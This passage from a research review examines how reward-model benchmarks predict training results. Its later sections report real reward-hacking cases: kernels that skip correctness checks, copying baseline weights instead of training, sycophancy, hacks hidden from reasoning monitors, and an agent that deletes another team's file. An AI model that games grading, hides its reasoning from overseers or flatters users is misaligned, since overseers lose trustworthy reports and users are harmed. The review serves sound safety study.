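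With a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. However, ranking many responses takes more comparisons. When the researchers instead fixed the number of pairwise comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit diminished quickly, and they gave no significant advantage for PPO.

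*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of building a math test for reward models. It used 14 public reward models, including five that score each step of a solution. For each of the 14, it traced how accuracy improved as n rose to 1,024 and compared this curve with the one for perfect selection. Its "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the curve for perfect selection.

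Despite its name, this quantity mostly measures missed gains. It is close to one minus recovery, averaged over different amounts of selection. A reward model that selected answers at random would score about 1, even though the accuracy of the selected answers would never fall.

The table shows how well six of the tests predicted it when the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. A reward model passed an item only if it scored the right answer above every wrong one. The last column gives r², the square of the Pearson correlation.

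| Right answer | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o solution | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o solution | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o solution | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o solution | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

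Scores on the math part of RewardBench (first row) predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and leave out many steps, while GPT-4o's average 407. A reward model can therefore often tell the two answers to a problem apart by length or style, without checking the mathematics. OpenAssistant's small reward model got 95% on this test but only 20% when Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's.

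Most of the improvement came from making right and wrong answers look alike and taking the wrong ones from many models. Adding more wrong answers helped a little more. These changes expose a reward model to a wider variety of convincing mistakes, as best-of-n does when n is large. In a smaller test with nine reward models and best-of-16, the improved design also beat RewardBench on programming tasks, but the safety results were less clear because a language model had to judge the outcomes.

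### RewardBench 2 and its predecessors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on similar principles. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. A random choice is right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on topic.

A sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the spread of scores among the right answers, so this part tests the size of score differences as well as their order.

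The team scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and had each one choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy, on seven standard tasks. The benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result across tasks. Stronger policies gave more correct responses among the 16, so the choice of reward model made less difference and the results were less informative. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room for improvement and to reward models of very uneven quality.

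Malik and colleagues also describe two earlier benchmarks with different standards of correctness. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena and another based on right and wrong answers to five established tests. RMB uses real users' prompts and includes comparisons of more than two responses, but a language model decides which responses are better. High accuracy on RMB can therefore mean that a reward model agrees with the language model's mistakes. Malik and colleagues did not test how well RMB predicts training results.

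They did give PPE scores for the 17 reward models they used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores for these models.

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, Pearson | Best-of-16, Spearman | PPO, Pearson | PPO, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| PPE, people's votes | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| PPE, right or wrong answers | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

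For PPO, the two kinds of correlation give opposite impressions. The benchmarks can identify a terrible reward model, but here they could not rank the reasonable ones. The 17 reward models include three that the team deliberately made poor by training them on flipped preferences. The worst scored 6% on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and training with it cut the policy's average task score from 54 to 38. Without that model, the Pearson correlation for RewardBench 2 falls from 0.72 to 0.21.

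RewardBench 2's stricter format, which requires the good response to beat three others, had no visible advantage here. The part of PPE based on people's votes compares only two responses at a time, and it ranked the best-of-16 results at least as well. However, the benchmarks also differ in their prompts and standards, and 17 reward models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the format.

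### Reward models from a different lineage

The rank correlation for PPO is weak because, beyond a moderate level, higher reward model accuracy made no measurable difference to the policies' task scores. Nine of the reward models were reasonably accurate, came from the same Tulu 3 family as the policy, and were trained on prompts similar to those in the PPO runs. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 50 to 69, but the policies trained with them all had average task scores between 59.5 and 60.7.

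Three other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. They had the three highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16. Yet policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. Two Tulu-based reward models with different training prompts fell in between, at 57.0 and 58.5. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

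The Llama-based reward models chose so well among the starting policy's own responses that poor judgement of those responses probably does not explain why training failed. They may have misjudged the new outputs that training produced, or their scores may have been less spread out, in which case the same KL penalty would have held the policy back more. Malik and colleagues did not test either explanation. They did find that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but this does not explain the failure. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own base model, rather than use the highest-scoring reward model as it is.

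These results don't show whether errors on the best-scoring outputs become harmful late in training. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint from any of several runs, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that reached the same peak and stayed there. This makes sense for developers who stop training at the right time, but it leaves much of the damage from overoptimization out of the results.

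### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their theory of benign and harmful errors to design harm-aware accuracy, a measure specific to a particular policy. Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as correct if the preferred response outscores every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts an item as correct if every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own outputs on that prompt.

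For example, a reward model might score the preferred response 2 and a rejected one 3. If the policy's outputs average 4, this mistake doesn't count against harm-aware accuracy, because training would make the rejected response less likely anyway. If they average 2.5, the mistake counts. The researchers estimated the average from ten of the policy's own outputs per prompt, so harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

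The measure effectively ignores mistakes among outputs with below-average proxy scores, so it measures accuracy on the top-scoring outputs, though over a very broad range of them.

To test harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 public reward models, repeating each run three times. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with the gain were below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Based on the published averages, the Spearman correlation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was about 0.14 with ordinary accuracy and 0.29 with harm-aware accuracy. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, it was about −0.2 with either measure.

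With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the individual correlations are very uncertain. The models' ordinary accuracies also covered a narrow range, from 78% to 86%, which would keep the correlations low even if accuracy mattered a great deal over a wider range.

A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward gave the largest gain for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It lowered the gold score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9 points, whereas every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. Neither accuracy measure predicted this drop, since its ordinary accuracy was 83% for every policy and its harm-aware accuracy was 85% for both Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the policy it helped most.

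The researchers also tried giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce, since errors on unlikely responses should matter less in a short training run. This did not consistently improve the predictions.

When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy on those prompts, at 39%, but it ranked second or third among the reward models for training each of the two Llama policies and OLMo. An auditor may therefore learn more from a reward model's accuracy on prompts like those in training than from its place on a public leaderboard.

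### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps on three tasks: judging whether an answer was relevant, factual or complete. Test accuracy on factuality ranged from 64% to 77%. They then used the reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. For every task and model size, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

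If accuracy had no effect and a researcher compared 20 reward models, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only 5% of the time. Finding that another reward model did best is therefore weak evidence that high accuracy makes policies worse. A clear decline in policy performance at high accuracy that appeared again in repeated runs would be stronger evidence.

Three other reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, evaluated the final policies. These models were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so the study can't establish that people would prefer the same policies. It also used only one dataset and one reward model design.

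Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the reward models differ in score spread, which Razin and colleagues showed can affect training speed. In the relevance and completeness tasks, the reward models that trained the best small policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones. But in the factuality task they gave less variable rewards, so score spread doesn't explain all the results either.

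The study and the other comparisons do support the narrower conclusion that the most accurate reward model in a group is not necessarily the best one for training.

### Do measures of the top predict better?

Three of these studies compare a measure that emphasizes the top of the ranking with one that covers all of it, but none tests a very narrow slice, such as the top 1% of outputs by proxy score. Harm-aware accuracy did somewhat better than ordinary accuracy, but it covers roughly the upper half of the proxy scores.

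Wen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave each reward model five responses per prompt, calculated several measures, and correlated each measure with the results of best-of-1,280 and PPO.

| Measure on five responses | Correlation with best-of-n result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
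| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Reciprocal gold rank of the chosen response | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Recovery | 0.666 | 0.670 |

The last three measures emphasize the best-scoring responses, and they predicted no better than the first three. All the differences are within the variation between samples of test responses.

This result is fair evidence against the simple version of the claim, but the experiment was very unlikely to show a large difference. The ten reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels the researchers had flipped at random. Flipping more labels probably makes a reward model worse across the whole range of scores, so any reasonable measure would rank the ten in much the same order. Also, the top response in a list of five represents the top fifth of outputs, whereas best-of-1,280 depends on roughly the top thousandth.

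Kim and colleagues studied reward models from many developers, which probably had more varied faults. The researchers scored each test in two ways. The strict score requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one, so one high-scoring wrong answer fails the item. The average score is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The r² values below are calculated from their published results for each reward model on MATH500.

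| Test | Score | Best-of-64, MetaMATH-Mistral (14 reward models) | PPO, MetaMATH-Mistral (10 reward models) | PPO, Llama 3 8B (9 reward models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right answers, three wrong | Strict | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Three right answers, three wrong | Average | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One right answer, nine wrong | Strict | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| One right answer, nine wrong | Average | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

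For best-of-64, the strict score predicted better than the average score on one test and equally well on the other. For PPO, the average score predicted slightly better in all four comparisons. The researchers explain that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a strictly correct ranking, which agrees with the theory that errors on middling outputs can affect training speed.

The PPO runs also optimized much less strongly than best-of-64 sampling. Starting from MetaMATH-Mistral, best-of-64 solved up to 56% of the problems, while no PPO policy solved more than 30.2%. The ten PPO policies were all within about four points of one another, and each result has a standard error of about two points. These runs show that average accuracy can be a good guide to mild training, but they don't test what would happen if training continued until the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring answers.

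Whether a benchmark seems to work can depend on how agreement between rankings is measured. As noted earlier, the two rankings of six reward models in the personalized benchmark by Ma and colleagues had an NDCG of 0.92 but a Spearman correlation of 0.26. If gains run from 6 for the best reward model to 1 for the worst, random orderings would average an NDCG of 0.85, so 0.92 is not far above chance. The rankings agreed on the best reward model, but with six candidates, this would happen by chance one time in six.

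## Observations from deployed and frontier systems

Companies and outside testers have sometimes checked a real AI system's highest-scoring outputs and found that the overseer had misjudged them. Several of these cases involve reward hacking, where the system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The clearest examples come from programming, because anyone who has the code can rerun it.

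### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system used evolutionary optimization, which selects on a proxy score, as best-of-n does, but repeatedly generates new variants from earlier winners. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

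The overseer for Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer was a program that checked each kernel's output and measured its running time. The system's paper, by Lange and others at Sakana, describes the resulting archive of kernels as "verified". After Sakana released the kernels, a reader tested some of them and discovered that the evaluation was faulty. Sakana acknowledged in a statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), that the system had in a number of cases avoided the correctness check by exploiting the evaluation code's use of memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers had been unable to confirm the claimed speedups.

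Lange and his co-authors had tested the system on KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar trick, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory that already holds the right answer. In another trick, the model writes a real kernel but never calls it, and simpler or existing code does the computation.

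A kernel that skips the computation is faster than any kernel that performs it, so ranking the accepted kernels by speed puts these fakes first. Suppose the correctness check accepts 990 correct kernels that are up to 3 times as fast as PyTorch, and ten fakes that appear to be 50 times as fast. Then 99% of the accepted kernels are correct, but the ten fastest are all fakes.

Hardware limits speed, so a developer can check whether a claimed speed makes sense, as the Stanford lab recommends. A kernel that must read one gigabyte from memory, on a chip that can read two terabytes per second, needs at least half a millisecond. A shorter measured time must be an error, even if nobody has found the flaw. Essay scores have no comparable limit to check against.

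Another check is to hold back some of the tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* ran three frontier models in five agent configurations on kernels and other algorithms, and evaluated the code on realistic tasks that the agents could not access. If the agent's own score rises but the score on the hidden tasks does not, the improvement isn't real.

### METR's tests of frontier models

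METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. One of its tasks asked a model to make a fine-tuning script run faster while leaving the resulting weights almost unchanged. The overseer was an evaluation script that measured the training time and compared the new weights with a baseline. A model could copy the baseline weights and skip the training, as *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains. METR found hacking in almost 100% of attempts at this task.

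Copied weights match the baseline exactly, whereas a legitimate speedup may change them slightly. Copying is also much faster than training. The evaluation would reject a script that trained the model badly, but a script that copied the weights without training would beat any legitimate solution on both speed and closeness to the baseline.

METR reported such exploits especially for OpenAI's o3 model, and BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, published an independent attempt to replicate the result with o3. BlueDot chose one of METR's tasks because it was especially easy to hack, so the hacking rate METR reported for that task is weak evidence of how often models hacked ordinary tasks.

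Asking for honest work did not reliably prevent hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt also asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended. If hacks always outscore honest attempts, a rate of 80% means that even best-of-2 would return a hack 96% of the time.

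To detect hacking, METR looked for abnormally high scores and used language-model judges and classifiers. Looking for abnormal scores amounts to auditing the top of the ranking, and it works well when hacks score far above honest solutions. It would miss a hack that scores only slightly higher, like the one in Gans's three-output example, but best-of-n would still select that hack.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

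When users' approval is part of the reward, developers may mistake a flawed score for success. An update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

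OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced answer 0.2 above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If only one new signal is added and makes up a quarter of the total score, the balanced answer still wins by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If both are added and each makes up a quarter, the flattering answer wins by 0.05.

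OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for the thumbs signal, but called it often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests that the signal was more useful for identifying bad answers than for choosing among answers that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT users rate an answer before they know its consequences, as the shopping customers did when they rated a conversation before receiving the product.

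Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had also rewarded thumbs ratings, so this test was likely to repeat the overseer's mistake.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as wrong. By April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block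 a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading measure of success. It is weaker evidence about overseer accuracy on the best-scoring outputs, because OpenAI did not publish the scores of the sycophantic answers. The update also changed the model's use of memory and included fresher data. In its post-mortem, OpenAI reported no training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so the signal's contribution to the sycophancy is unknown.

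The gold standard is also in some doubt, because experts' judgments only approximate the quality that users want. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. An answer that one user finds supportive may seem insincere to another.

### A reward model that favored goblins

A narrower error became public in April 2026, when OpenAI explained why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. As MIRI recounts, a reward model had scored outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar outputs without them. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, creating a feedback loop that made multiple models fixate on creatures.

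Repeated mild selection can have the same effect as one round of very strong selection. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers mention a creature, and that these answers always outscore the others. If the developer trains each new model to reproduce the previous model's best-of-4 winners, the share of answers that mention a creature rises to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds. One round of best-of-256 would also reach 92%, because each round of best-of-4 multiplies the effective number of draws by four. In practice, the reward model's scores would also depend on other differences between answers, so the rise would probably be slower.

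An answer that mentions a goblin can otherwise be good, so this error is closer to ranking good answers in the wrong order than to accepting bad ones. Each mistake may do little harm, but the habit becomes a problem when it appears in a large share of answers. An auditor who graded answers one at a time might not notice it.

### Gemini 4 Argon and hidden hacks

Auditing is harder when training also changes the evidence that auditors rely on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for hacking applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

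| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

At the start, someone reading the reasoning could have caught up to 89% of the hacks, but by the end this had fallen to 64%. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair measure of its frequency, the number of hacks rose by 26%, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. An auditor who only counted hacking-related terms would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

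In a comparable run where the overseer could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Penalizing openly discussed hacks leaves silent hacks with higher scores, so training favors the hacks the overseer is least able to recognize. Unlike most reports from real systems, this one gives figures from before and after training, although for a small experimental run.

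### How common such errors are

Most of these cases became public because something had gone visibly wrong. Companies have less reason to write about an overseer whose errors did no noticeable harm, so these cases cannot show how often errors on the best-scoring outputs matter. Companies also seldom publish an overseer's accuracy on ordinary outputs, and without it, nobody can tell whether the overseer was unusually inaccurate on the best-scoring outputs or unreliable throughout. Outsiders can rarely find out for themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organization's access to internal models and nonpublic information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as unprecedented.

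Systematic audits avoid the bias towards known failures. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that use a command line. The overseers were programs, typically written by hand, that checked the final result. Frontier models given only the task description could hack 323 of the tasks (16%).

Errors of this kind could change which agent ranks first. Suppose an agent honestly solves 70% of the tasks, and the tasks with flawed checks are no harder or easier than the rest. It could raise its score to about 75% by hacking every flawed task it couldn't solve. If the leading agents are only a few points apart, this could put a less capable agent first while hardly affecting the correlation between score and ability across all agents. Zhong and colleagues propose a method that alternates between hacking the checks and repairing them, so that developers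 don't have to fix each one by hand.

Hacking rates also vary by model. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An overseer that measured only the space freed would have given the deletion a high score.

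Even a hack rate of 0.8% could matter under strong selection. If hacks outscored every honest attempt, best-of-100 would return a hack 55% of the time. The risk is probably uneven across tasks, because 0.8% is an average over all the scenarios and may represent only a few runs. Hacks could be confined to a few tasks like METR's fine-tuning task, where nearly every attempt was a hack.
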